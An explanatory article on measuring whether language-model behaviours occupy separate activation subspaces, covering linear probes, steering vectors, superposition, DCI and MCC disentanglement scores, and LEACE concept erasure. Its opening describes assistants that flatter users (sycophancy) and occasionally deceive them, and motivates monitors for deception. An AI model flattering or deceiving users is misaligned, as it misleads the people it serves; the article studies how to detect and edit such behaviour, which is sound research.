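# Disentanglement metrics for language models: do behaviours occupy independent subspaces?

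## What does it mean for two behaviours to be separate inside a language model?

A large language model is a neural network that generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict text and then, in post-training, to act as an assistant. The finished model refuses some requests, flatters some users (sycophancy) and occasionally deceives them. Researchers call these recurring patterns behaviours, and look for traces of them in the numbers the model computes while producing an answer. They want to know whether each behaviour has its own compact region among those numbers or shares one with other behaviours. A monitor for deception or an edit that suppresses sycophancy is easier to trust if it doesn't also detect or change something else.

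Sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with the user or flattery, is an example. A user believes that 18 minus 12 is 5 and asks the model for the answer. The model may agree, or it may correct the user and answer 6. It may also put praise ("You are brilliant") before either reply. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025), which uses this example in its experiments, labels praise followed by the answer 5 as both sycophantic praise and sycophantic agreement. Both behaviours are visible in the text, but the text does not show whether the model computed them together or separately.

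### Activations and the residual stream

Most current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. For every token the model keeps a vector, that is, a list of numbers of fixed length d. Each layer computes an update from this vector and adds the update to it, in two steps:

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

The attention step brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP, a small feed-forward network, then transforms each token's vector separately. Both steps normalise their input first. Because layers add to the vector rather than replacing it, researchers speak of a residual stream running through the model. Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) introduced this picture. The vector at one layer for one token is called an activation. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) studies how to extract concepts from the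 residual stream, in models whose activations have between 2,048 and 2,560 numbers.

An activation late in a sentence depends on all the tokens before it, so the activation at the end of an answer can reflect the user's false sum, the reply and any praise. Vennemeyer and colleagues measured activations at the token that ends the sentence.

### Directions and subspaces

An activation of d numbers is a point in a d-dimensional space. A direction is a line in that space along which a concept varies. A concept is any property that examples can have, such as a behaviour. In a two-dimensional example, the plain correction, with no praise, is at (0, 0), agreement adds (1, 0), and praise adds (1, 1). The answer that only agrees is then at (1, 0), the correction with praise at (1, 1), and the answer that praises and agrees at (2, 1). These four points are the corners of a parallelogram. The two directions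 are oblique, meaning they are neither parallel nor at right angles. The angle between them is 45 degrees, which gives a cosine of about 0.71. A cosine of 0 would mean the directions were orthogonal (at right angles), and 1 would mean they were identical.

Some concepts need more than one direction. A subspace is the set of all points we can reach by combining a few directions, so one direction gives a line through the origin and two give a plane. To project an activation h onto a subspace, we drop a perpendicular from h to the subspace and take the point where they meet. If the columns of a matrix U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, the projection is UUᵀh. Removing the subspace leaves h − UUᵀh. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) divides activation space in this way into a concept subspace and its orthogonal complement, which is everything perpendicular to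 it. In the drawing, removing the agreement direction sets the first coordinate to 0 and flattens the parallelogram onto the vertical axis.

Some evidence suggests that language models use subspaces in their computation. In the two language models that *Talking Heads* analyses, layers write features into small subspaces of the residual stream, and later layers read them from there.

### Reading a behaviour and changing it

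A linear probe is a small classifier that predicts a concept from an activation. It multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. Researchers find the weights by training on labelled examples, usually with logistic regression. In the drawing, a probe with weights (0, 1) uses only the second coordinate, which is 1 for both praising answers and 0 for the other two. A probe with weights (1, −1) subtracts the second coordinate from the first and gets 1 for both agreeing answers and 0 for the corrections. Each probe classifies all four answers correctly, whether or not the other behaviour is present. For a concept with more than two values, a probe has one set of weights per value, and these sets together define a subspace. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues,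 2026) uses a subspace with C − 1 dimensions for a concept with C classes.

The difference-in-means direction requires no training. It is the mean activation of the examples with a behaviour minus the mean of the examples without it:

w = mean(h with the behaviour) − mean(h without it)

With equal numbers of the four answers, the agreeing ones average (1.5, 0.5) and the corrections average (0.5, 0.5). The difference is (1, 0), exactly the agreement direction. But if every agreeing answer also contained praise and no correction did, the difference would be (2, 1), which mixes agreement and praise even though it would be labelled as agreement. Vennemeyer and colleagues guarded against this by varying praise independently of whether the user's claim was correct.

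To score such a direction, researchers take its dot product with each activation, as with a probe, and usually measure how well the results rank the examples with AUROC. This is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, counting ties as half, so guessing gives 0.5. Along the direction (1, 0), the agreeing answers score 1 and 2 and the corrections score 0 and 1. Three of the four possible pairs are in the right order and one is tied, which gives an AUROC of 0.875. The trained probe reached 1 on the same points.

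The shortfall comes from praise, which also moves an activation to the right. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, describe the same situation for a truth direction at an oblique angle to another feature. Logistic regression tilts its weights away from the truth direction to avoid interference from that feature. The difference in means recovers the truth direction itself, but classifies less well unless one corrects for the spread of the data. In their tests on true and false statements, the two methods classified about equally well, and the difference-in-means directions had more causal influence on the output. The gap in classification can be larger elsewhere. In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, a trained linear classifier outperformed the difference in means by a median of only 0.008 in AUROC, but by 0.117 on the 22 hard cases out of 102. A low score for a difference-in-means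 direction is therefore poor evidence that the information is missing.

Steering edits a model's activations while it runs, rather than only reading them. The simplest method adds a multiple of a direction, h′ = h + αv, where α sets the strength and a negative α suppresses the behaviour. Adding (1, 0) to the plain correction moves it to where the agreeing answer lies and leaves the praise probe's reading at 0. Adding the agreement probe's weights, (1, −1), instead would be a mistake because it lowers the praise reading by 1. Probes and steering vectors are both stored as lists of d numbers, but Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that they are different mathematical objects. If one changes the coordinates by a matrix A, a steering vector v becomes Av, whereas probe weights w must become A⁻ᵀw (the inverse transpose of A times w)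 to give the same readings.

### Four senses of "separate"

People who call two behaviours separate may mean any of four things, and the drawing gives a different verdict on different ones.

| Sense | Test | Agreement and praise in the drawing |
|---|---|---|
| Distinguishable | A probe for each behaviour predicts it correctly, whatever the other does | Yes |
| Orthogonal | The cosine between the two directions is 0 | No, it is 0.71 |
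| Readable after removal | A probe still finds one behaviour once the other's direction is gone | Yes, with a weaker signal |
| Changeable alone | Steering one behaviour leaves the other unchanged in the model's output | Depends on the later layers |

Two directions can thus be perfectly distinguishable without being perpendicular. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) draws the same picture with the concepts "cat" and "happy" and gives the general reason. A probe for one concept must be perpendicular to the other concept's direction, but the two concepts' directions need not be perpendicular to each other. The paper also constructs large sets of concepts whose directions all point nearly the same way, yet linear probes can still read every concept accurately. This construction relies on long vectors. When the directions and the probe weights all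 have length close to 1, the directions must be nearly perpendicular for the probes to read the concepts accurately.

Angles also depend on the coordinates. With suitably slanted axes, the two directions in the drawing become perpendicular, and the probes, recomputed to match, give exactly the same readings as before. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) summarises an account in which theorists use this freedom to define a different measure of angle, the causal inner product, under which concepts that do not logically interfere have orthogonal directions. Steering one of these concepts would then ideally leave the others unchanged. An ordinary cosine of zero between two activation directions does not guarantee this.

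Removing the agreement direction only partly removes praise. The praising answers now lie at (0, 1) and the others at (0, 0), so praise is still readable, but the gap between the two groups has shrunk from 1.41 to 1. In general, the fraction of a step that survives is the sine of the angle between the directions. At 10 degrees it is about 17%, and a probe may not be able to find such a small gap in real activations, which vary for many other reasons.

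A model's output depends on what later layers do with an activation, which the directions within a single layer don't show. Suppose that agreement and praise had orthogonal directions, but a later layer added praise whenever agreement was strong. Steering towards agreement would then produce praise as well. Vennemeyer and colleagues note, before their own steering tests, that two behaviours may lie in different directions without the model using them independently. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) has since shown by experiment that this happens.

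### More concepts than dimensions

A space of d dimensions can hold at most d mutually orthogonal directions, and a language model presumably needs to represent far more concepts than that. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a small network to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were often active together, the network represented only the two most important ones, at right angles. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. Representing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. It causes interference, which means that reading one feature also picks up a little of the others.

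*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows why it helps for features to be active only rarely, using the case of three features in a plane. Their directions are 120 degrees apart, so each pair has a cosine of −½. If only one feature is active, with strength t, the three readings are t, −t/2 and −t/2, and setting negative readings to 0 recovers the true values exactly. If all three are equally active, their vectors cancel, and the result is the same as if none were active.

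High-dimensional spaces have room for far more concepts than a plane. Garg and colleagues proved that if at most k of m concepts are active at a time, a number of dimensions proportional to k² log m is enough for linear probes to read all m concepts to a fixed accuracy. For a fixed k, the number of concepts that fit can therefore grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. This makes a small cosine weaker evidence that two behaviours are separate. Two random directions in 2,048 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in magnitude, so we would expect almost any unrelated pair to be nearly orthogonal.

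Whether two concepts overlap in a model may depend on whether they occur together. Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, trained a toy network with 12 dimensions on 40 features in two groups of 20, with at most one feature from each group active at a time. Features within a group overlapped, while the two groups occupied orthogonal subspaces. If the same holds for an assistant's behaviours, agreement and correction would tend to share a subspace because they exclude each other, and praise would have its own because it can accompany either. A toy network is weak evidence about a real assistant, but the result offers a reason why independent subspaces might form.

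### A working hypothesis

Directions, probes and steering vectors all rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that neural networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish a strong version, which covers every concept a network uses, from a weak version, which covers some. The strong version has counterexamples. Models represent the days of the week and the months of the year on a circle, which needs two dimensions, and numbers in two-digit addition on a spiral. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, because one can always say that a counterexample is not among the concepts it covers. In practice the hypothesis is an approximation, and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists the usual departures from it: directions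 drift from layer to layer and orthogonality is rarely perfect, though steering often works anyway.

Lee and colleagues propose testing the hypothesis one case at a time, for a stated model, layer, concept and set of examples. They also propose separating the claim that a concept is readable from the claim that the model uses it. The result can depend on the choice of concept. In a network trained on the board game Othello, linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were right only 62 to 75% of the time. Accuracy rose to 99% when researchers relabelled the same pieces as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent.

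## Where do disentanglement scores come from, and how are they computed?

Disentanglement scores come from research on image models, where researchers can generate the data themselves. Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, rendered 200,000 small pictures of a teapot. For each picture they drew five properties, called generating factors, independently at random: two viewing angles (azimuth and elevation) and the amounts of red, green and blue. Generating factors are concepts in the sense used so far, except that the researcher knows all of them and their exact values in every picture. Several models then compressed each picture into ten numbers. In this literature, each number is a feature and the ten together are the picture's representation, whereas in the work on superposition a feature is a concept.

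By the usual informal definition, a representation is disentangled if a change in one factor leads to a change in one feature (*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, 2018). When Eastwood and Williams wrote, most researchers still judged disentanglement by eye. They varied one feature, had the network redraw the picture, and checked whether only one property, such as colour or angle, changed.

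### Why unlabelled data are not enough

Many researchers hoped that a network could discover the factors from unlabelled images. A small example shows the difficulty. Take two independent factors, z₁ and z₂, that both follow the standard bell curve, and rotate them by 45 degrees:

a = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

b = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

The new pair is also independent and follows the same bell curve, but changing z₁ now changes both a and b. Both pairs can produce the same images with the same probabilities. A method that recovers z₁ and z₂ perfectly has therefore failed to recover a and b, and it is impossible to tell from the images which pair is the real one.

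*A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) proves that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible without assumptions about both the model and the data. This is because, for any two or more independent factors with a probability density, infinitely many transformations mix the factors completely while leaving their joint distribution unchanged. Such transformations exist even for uniformly distributed factors, where a plain rotation would change the distribution. The theorem doesn't rule out success in practice, since real data may have a structure that the right assumptions exploit.

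In the same paper, Locatello and colleagues tested how well the assumptions built into existing methods worked by training more than 14,000 models with six methods on eight image datasets. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores on average. Method and regularisation strength together explained 59%, and the rest was due to the random seed. The researchers found no reliable way to identify the good runs without labels.

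Most studies of behaviours in language models use labels, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. But it does mean that methods that search activations for concepts without labels need an extra assumption, such as that only a few concepts are active at a time.

### The importance matrix

Eastwood and Williams replaced inspection by eye with three scores, for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness (DCI). To compute them, they first trained a separate predictor for each concept, with all the features as input. The predictors were either lasso models, which are linear regressions that push unhelpful weights to zero, or random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees.

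Each predictor yields an importance for every feature. For the lasso this is the absolute size of the feature's weight, and for the forest it depends on how often the trees split on that feature. The importances form a matrix R with one row per feature and one column per concept, so that Rᵢⱼ is the importance of feature i for predicting concept j. Here is a matrix for three features and two concepts, with the resulting scores at the edges:

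| | Concept 1 | Concept 2 | Disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.53 |
| Feature 2 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Feature 3 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Completeness | 0.64 | 0.14 | |

Disentanglement is a property of a row. We divide the row by its sum to get proportions P, and then measure how evenly they are spread with the entropy. For K concepts,

Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log_K Pᵢⱼ

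With the logarithm in base K, a feature that matters for only one concept scores 1, and a feature that matters equally for all of them scores 0. The first row sums to 1. Its entropy in base 2 is 0.47, which leaves a disentanglement of 0.53. The second and third rows sum to 0.5 and normalize to (0.1, 0.9), so they get the same score. The overall score is an average weighted by each feature's share of the total importance, here ½, ¼ and ¼, so features that predict nothing don't affect it. Since all three rows score the same, the average is also 0.53.

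Completeness applies the same formula to the columns, with the logarithm in base L for L features. The first column, (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), is concentrated on one feature and scores 0.64. The second, (0.1, 0.45, 0.45), scores 0.14 because two features share the concept's information equally. The unweighted average over the concepts is 0.39. Features 2 and 3 are just as disentangled as feature 1, so low completeness doesn't mean a feature mixes concepts.

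Completeness also depends on how many features there are. If two features share a concept equally and no others contribute, the concept's completeness is 0.37 in a representation of three features but 0.91 in one of 2,048. In the larger representation, a concept spread evenly over about 45 features scores 0.5. A completeness score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the number of features.

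Informativeness is the predictors' error on pictures they were not trained on. It is needed because the other two scores use only relative importance, so they can be high even when every predictor is poor.

All three scores depend on both the representation and the predictor. Eastwood and Williams scored the same features from principal component analysis, a standard linear compression, at 0.29 for disentanglement with the lasso and 0.50 with the random forest. Switching from the lasso to the random forest also raised the score of a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses pictures and reconstructs them, from 0.67 to 0.86. We can compare two DCI scores only if the same kind of predictor produced both.

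### The entropy objection

Sepliarskaia, Kiseleva and de Rijke (2019), in *How to Not Measure Disentanglement*, object to using entropy. They imagine 11 features and 11 concepts, where each feature has an importance of 0.8 for its own concept and 0.02 for each of the other ten. By their reading of the definition, this representation is disentangled because every feature reflects one concept well and the others equally poorly, but its DCI disentanglement score is only 0.6.

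A feature with a fifth of its importance on the wrong concepts may not meet the definition. Because the score is based on entropy, it would rise to 0.79 if that misplaced 0.2 all fell on a single other concept. Yet a monitor for deception might well work better with a feature that responds very slightly to ten other behaviours than with one that responds noticeably to sycophancy, even though the second feature would score higher.

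Sepliarskaia and colleagues also give a case where the score is too high. One feature has an importance of 1 for its concept and 0 for the other. The second feature has importances of only 0.01 and 0.09, so it captures almost nothing. It also gets very little weight in the average, so the score is still 0.957. The problem should show up in the informativeness score, if the researcher reports it.

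*DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) revises the framework but keeps entropy. It requires each column of R to sum to 1, so that every concept has the same total weight, and reverses the informativeness scale so that 1 is the best value. It also shows how to compute importances for predictors that have no built-in measure of them, such as neural networks. These changes don't answer the objection, because the columns in the 11-concept example already sum to 1 and it still scores 0.6.

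Other scores have the opposite weakness. For each concept, the mutual information gap finds the two features that share the most information with it and measures the difference between them. This tests completeness, but doesn't penalise a feature for encoding two concepts. Locatello and colleagues show two models that look about equally disentangled when one varies their features. The first model scores higher on the mutual information gap (0.66 against 0.33) but lower on DCI disentanglement (0.77 against 0.94). Rankings also changed when the researchers kept the same formula but estimated the matrix differently. They recommend the DCI formula, ideally with two different estimates of the matrix.

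### Explicitness

DCI-ES adds two scores to DCI, explicitness (E) and size (S). Explicitness measures how complicated a predictor must be to make full use of the representation. Size is the number of concepts divided by the number of features.

To compute it, one trains predictors of increasing capacity, for example neural networks with wider and wider layers, and plots the error of each against its capacity. Let A be the area between this curve and the lowest error it reaches. Then

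E = 1 − A / [½ (κ_max − κ_min)(ℓ_base − ℓ_best)]

where κ is the capacity, ℓ_base the error of a predictor that ignores the features, and ℓ_best the lowest error possible. If the simplest predictor already does as well as any other, A is 0 and E is 1. If the error falls in a straight line from ℓ_base to ℓ_best as capacity grows, E is 0.

For the rotated pair a and b from earlier, recovering either z₁ or z₂ requires both features with equal weight, so every entry of the importance matrix is 0.5, and disentanglement and completeness are both 0. Yet a linear predictor recovers both factors exactly, so informativeness and explicitness are both 1. Eastwood and colleagues ran a similar test with seven factors from photographs of a robot arm. When they mixed the true values linearly, neural-network predictors gave a disentanglement of 0.13 but an informativeness and explicitness of 1.0. When they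 instead added noise to each value separately, disentanglement was 0.97 and informativeness fell to 0.89.

They also compared the scores with performance on 14 simple tasks, using 30 learned representations. Explicitness correlated at 0.96 with the performance of linear predictors, while disentanglement and completeness correlated much more weakly. The tasks were simple functions of the same seven factors, so easily readable factors were likely to help, but the result suggests that a linear monitor can work without neatly separated features.

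Explicitness also depends on the predictor. Random forests struggle with mixtures because they split on one feature at a time, and using them lowered the explicitness of the linearly mixed values from 1.0 to 0.72. Longer representations also tend to score higher. For networks that compressed the robot-arm photographs, explicitness rose from 0.72 with 10 features to 0.93 with 500, and language-model activations have even more features.

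### The mean correlation coefficient

Researchers in the neighbouring field of identifiable representation learning, which studies when a model is guaranteed to recover the true factors, more often use a simpler score called the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) traces MCC to Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016). In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) reviewed 62 papers from this field and found that 25 used MCC and only two used DCI. Researchers still use MCC, for example in *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026).

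*ICE-BeeM* (2020) describes how to calculate the MCC. The first step is to compute the absolute correlation between every feature and every concept. Features are then paired with concepts, using each at most once, to maximise the sum of their correlations. The MCC is the average correlation over these pairs. Suppose feature 1 correlates at 0.7 with agreement and 0.6 with praise, and feature 2 at 0.2 with agreement and 0.5 with praise. The best pairing assigns agreement to feature 1 and praise to feature 2, giving an MCC of 0.6. Without the pairing rule, feature 1 would count for both concepts and the average would be 0.65.

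MCC is 1 when each concept has a feature that is a rescaled copy of it. The rotated pair still gets 0.71 despite its DCI disentanglement of 0, because each of its features correlates at 1/√2 with each factor. A middling MCC may therefore mean that the features are thoroughly mixed, or that they are well separated but noisy.

### What changes with language models

Disentanglement scores depend on the list of concepts used to compute them. For the teapot pictures, the program that drew them supplies this list, but nobody has one for the text a language model reads and writes. Sepliarskaia and colleagues point out that a rectangle can be described by its length and width, or equally well by its diagonal and width. Behaviours can also be divided in different ways. Suppose a feature is equally important for predicting agreement and praise, and for nothing else. It can get a disentanglement of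 1 if the researcher's list consists of sycophancy and refusal, but it gets 0.37 if the list consists of agreement, praise and refusal.

Concepts in text are also correlated, unlike the teapot's colour and angle. Kim and Mnih, who invented another early score, acknowledged that their definition suits synthetic data with independent factors better than most realistic datasets (quoted in Dang-Nhu, 2021, *Evaluating Disentanglement of Structured Representations*). Joshi and colleagues tested how correlation affects the scores by constructing representations with a known degree of mixing. As the concepts became more correlated, the MCC of a mixed representation rose as high as 0.97, close to that of a perfectly separated one. DCI disentanglement erred in the other direction, falling to nearly 0 for moderately mixed features even though they preserved all the information. Researchers can reduce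 the problem by varying the concepts independently, as Vennemeyer and colleagues did with praise, or by controlling the correlation, as Mueller and colleagues did. However, the score then describes the model on specially written examples, and results may differ in ordinary conversations.

Concepts that need several dimensions, such as the days of the week or the teapot's azimuth, which are both circular, get low completeness scores. The best network in Eastwood and Williams's comparison used three features for azimuth, two of which resembled a sine and a cosine. With the random forest, azimuth scored 0.59 for completeness and elevation scored 0.94. Because azimuth is circular, a better-organised network could not have avoided the low score entirely. MCC has the same weakness because it allows each concept only one feature. When Joshi and colleagues encoded each factor as a sine and a cosine,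 MCC dropped to about 0.85 although the factors were fully recoverable.

Long activations also create a statistical problem, because among thousands of features, some will correlate with any label by chance. Joshi and colleagues estimate that pure noise with m features and n examples gets an MCC of roughly √(2 ln m / n). For an activation of 4,096 numbers, this is about 0.18 with 500 examples and 0.41 with 100. They advise reporting the score of a random representation next to the real one. DCI disentanglement can also rise with length alone. For linearly mixed features, it rose from about 0.42 to 0.80 as the number of features grew from 1.5 to 10 times the number of concepts.

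DCI and MCC both treat the individual numbers in a representation as the candidates for carrying a concept. This made sense for image models trained to use each number separately. The most important difference in a language model is that its layers read activations through weight matrices, which can pick out any direction as easily as a coordinate axis, so there is little reason to expect a behaviour to line up with one of the 2,048 numbers. Rotating the axes could change DCI disentanglement from 1 to 0, even though probes recomputed for the new axes would work as well as before. Eastwood and Williams warned that when factors are recoverable only up to a rotation, informativeness remains valid but disentanglement and completeness do not. In Mueller and colleagues' experiments, disentanglement was high for features from sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a longer list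 of mostly zeros, but not for raw activations.

One remedy is to score groups of features instead of single ones. Dang-Nhu does this for image models that reserve a block of features for each object in a scene, by adding up the importances within each block. In the worked example, merging features 2 and 3 gives the rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). The completeness of the second concept rises from 0.14 to 0.53 because the two features that share it now count as one. The blocks in these image models are known in advance, but in a language model the corresponding unit is a subspace at an unknown angle to the axes. Researchers have to find that subspace before they can measure what information it contains and what information lies outside it.

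## How do probes test whether a concept fits inside a small subspace?

Researchers can split every activation into the part inside a subspace and the part outside it, then train probes on each part. The subspace can be at any angle to the axes. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, build four measures on this idea. Unlike DCI scores, the scores from these measures stay the same when the axes are rotated. The experiments cover gender and profession in BERT, a text model that fills in missing words, and speech sounds and speakers in HuBERT, a model of recorded speech. The results show how the measures work and where they can mislead, but not how a chat model represents behaviours such as sycophancy or refusal.

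### Retention, leakage, purity and interference

Suppose we have a subspace for concept A and want to know how it relates to a second concept, B. For each concept, we train one probe to predict it from inside the subspace and another to predict it from the remainder.

| Measure | Score | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention | Accuracy for A inside the subspace | Accuracy for A from the whole activation | Accuracy of always guessing A's commonest value |
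| Leakage | Accuracy for A outside the subspace | Accuracy of always guessing A's commonest value | Accuracy for A from the whole activation |
| Purity | Error rate for B inside the subspace | Error rate of always guessing B's commonest value | Error rate for B from the whole activation |
| Interference | Error rate for B outside the subspace | Error rate for B from the whole activation | Error rate of always guessing B's commonest value |

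Retention and leakage together test containment, meaning whether all the information about A lies in the subspace. Purity and interference test whether the subspace is disentangled from B. Purity is the error rate of a probe for B inside A's subspace, so higher is better.

To interpret these scores, we need to know their best and worst possible values. For example, a purity of 70% is perfect if always guessing the most common profession is wrong 70% of the time. We can also use these values to spot uninformative tests. If a probe can barely predict A from the whole activation, leakage will be low whichever subspace we choose.

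Retention measures whether we can read a concept from a subspace, and purity measures whether the subspace also holds a particular second concept. None of the four measures tests whether we can change A alone, because the probes don't use the model's output.

Naowarat and colleagues split their labelled examples into three sets, estimating the subspace on the first, training the probes on the second and computing the scores on the third. Earlier work on erasing concepts often found the subspace and trained the probes on the same examples, which hides any failure of the subspace to generalise.

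### Redundant copies

High retention alone does not show that a concept is confined to a subspace. Suppose every activation has three coordinates, (a, b, a), where a is 1 if concept A is present and 0 otherwise, and b does the same for concept B. Each concept is present half the time, independently of the other. If A's subspace is the first coordinate, a probe inside it predicts A perfectly, so retention is 100%. But the third coordinate is a copy of the first, so a probe on the remainder also predicts A perfectly, and leakage is 100% too. Purity is 50% and interference is 0%, which are both ideal values.

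The third coordinate would get the same four scores, so neither coordinate is the unique subspace of A. To contain A in one dimension, we need the direction (1, 0, 1), which covers both copies. Removing it turns every activation into (0, b, 0), and leakage drops to 50%, which is chance level.

Redundancy also undermines arguments from geometry. If a third concept varied along the third coordinate, researchers would find it either orthogonal or identical to A, depending on which copy of A they had picked. Naowarat and colleagues therefore advise checking both retention and leakage before drawing conclusions from a subspace's structure. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) makes the same point about probes in general, since many reach equal accuracy with different directions. It adds that finding a subspace doesn't determine what its individual directions mean,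 because rotating the axes within it leaves the subspace unchanged.

### Why estimators find different subspaces

Naowarat and colleagues compare five ways of estimating a subspace from labelled examples. Multinomial logistic regression trains a probe and takes the span of its weights. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) finds directions along which the class averages lie far apart relative to the spread within each class. Centroid principal component analysis takes the directions spanned by the class averages, without accounting for the spread. The covariance method takes the directions in which activations covary with the labels. For a yes/no concept, this is the difference-in-means direction. The fifth method is LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure.

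Logistic regression and LDA weight the best predictors of the label most heavily, so they may give little weight to a second copy of a concept. Suppose both copies of A in the example are noisy, and the noise has three times the standard deviation in coordinate 3 as in coordinate 1. LDA divides by the variance, so it weights coordinates 1 and 3 in the ratio 9 to 1. Removing the resulting direction takes away only 12% of the class difference in coordinate 3, and a new probe can read A from what is left. The covariance method removes both copies because it weights them equally when the class averages differ by the same amount in both coordinates, as they do here.

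*LEACE* (2023) proves that a concept is erased, meaning no linear classifier can predict it better than a constant guess, if and only if every class has the same mean activation. Equal means are sufficient because, for a convex loss such as the one logistic regression uses, a linear probe's average loss on a class is at least its loss at the class mean. If all the means are equal, the probe can do no better than always giving the prediction it makes at that shared mean.

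Many edits make the means equal. LEACE is the one that changes the activations least, in mean squared distance. It first whitens the activations, which means rescaling them so that they vary equally in all directions, then projects out the directions that covary with the label, and finally undoes the whitening. For a yes/no concept the three steps reduce to

h′ = h − d · wᵀ(h − μ) / wᵀd

where μ is the mean activation, d is the difference-in-means direction, and w is the covariance matrix's inverse times d, which points the same way as LDA's weights. LEACE thus reads the concept as LDA does but subtracts it along the difference in means. We should expect it to have LDA's retention and the covariance method's leakage, and in BERT it does. For profession, LEACE and LDA both retain 76.0%, and LEACE and the covariance method both leak 30.0%.

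An older method, iterative nullspace projection, trains a probe, removes the directions it uses, and repeats. *LEACE* reports that, for 18 parts of speech in BERT, 20 rounds of this removed 360 dimensions and still left some of the information readable, while the paper's own method, also called LEACE, removed 17 dimensions.

The guarantee has limits, even on the data used to fit it. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that LEACE removes at most one direction for a binary concept, and that equal overall means can still differ within each class of a task. Suppose flattering answers lie to the right of plain ones in conversations about mathematics, and equally far to the left in conversations about poetry. The overall means coincide, so LEACE removes nothing, but a probe trained only on mathematics could still detect flattery. The theorem also concerns average loss, so a linear score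 can still rank examples better than chance by AUROC.

### Gender, profession, phones and speakers

For BERT, Naowarat and colleagues used short biographies, each labelled with one of two genders and one of 28 professions. BERT turned each biography into one vector. For HuBERT, they used the eleventh layer's activations for short slices of audio, each labelled with one of 39 phones (speech sounds) and the speaker's identity. The table gives percentage scores for two of the estimators.

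| Subspace | Estimator | Retention | Leakage | Purity | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Logistic regression | 99.3 | 98.7 | 70.0 | 25.5 |
| | LEACE | 99.3 | 58.6 | 70.0 | 26.5 |
| | *Best / worst case* | 99.1 / 53.5 | 53.5 / 99.1 | 70.0 / 25.3 | 25.3 / 70.0 |
| Profession | Logistic regression | 77.7 | 63.8 | 13.5 | 0.8 |
| | LEACE | 76.0 | 30.0 | 26.6 | 15.1 |
| | *Best / worst case* | 74.7 / 30.0 | 30.0 / 74.7 | 46.5 / 0.9 | 0.9 / 46.5 |
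| Phone | Logistic regression | 87.0 | 85.6 | 93.1 | 22.6 |
| | LEACE | 82.6 | 29.6 | 94.3 | 21.2 |
| | *Best / worst case* | 87.8 / 7.8 | 7.8 / 87.8 | 97.3 / 20.1 | 20.1 / 97.3 |
| Speaker | Logistic regression | 47.3 | 63.0 | 73.8 | 12.4 |
| | LEACE | 48.9 | 54.4 | 88.3 | 12.5 |
| | *Best / worst case* | 79.9 / 2.7 | 2.7 / 79.9 | 92.2 / 12.2 | 12.2 / 92.2 |

Gender in BERT behaves like concept A in the three-coordinate example. Logistic regression finds a subspace that retains everything, yet a new probe is still 98.7% accurate after its removal. LEACE finds a different subspace with the same retention and far less leakage. A researcher who measured only retention could not have told the two apart. (Some scores slightly beat the "best" case because probes with fewer inputs can generalise better.)

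Disentanglement is not symmetric. The gender subspace looks perfectly disentangled from profession, which is unsurprising because a single direction could hardly encode 28 professions. The profession subspace, however, clearly overlaps with gender. Inside the logistic-regression subspace for profession, a probe identifies gender correctly 86.5% of the time, and removing the LEACE subspace for profession raises the error rate for gender from 0.9% to 15.1%. Some of this overlap may come from the biographies, since the share of women varies between professions, and no estimator can fully separate concepts that occur together in the data.

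In HuBERT, phones and speakers are well disentangled under LEACE, whichever subspace one starts from, but neither is fully contained in its subspace. LEACE's leakage should be at the guessing rate, but on unseen data it was 29.6% for phones, where guessing gives 7.8%, and 54.4% for speakers, where guessing gives 2.7%. Speakers are an especially hard test because the subspace was estimated from 40 people's voices and the probes had to recognise 40 different people. When Naowarat and colleagues estimated the subspace on the same data they used to train the probes, leakage fell to the guessing rate. Leakage at the guessing rate on the fitting data is therefore weak evidence of containment on new examples. Behaviours may pose the same problem as speakers, because nobody can list every form of deception when estimating its subspace.

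### Frozen and refitted probes

After editing the activations, we can use either a frozen probe or a refitted probe to check whether a concept is still readable. We train a frozen probe on the original activations and apply it unchanged to the edited ones. We train a refitted probe from scratch on the edited activations. Measuring leakage requires a refitted probe, because leakage is any information about the concept that remains after the edit, whether or not the concept can be read with the original probe.

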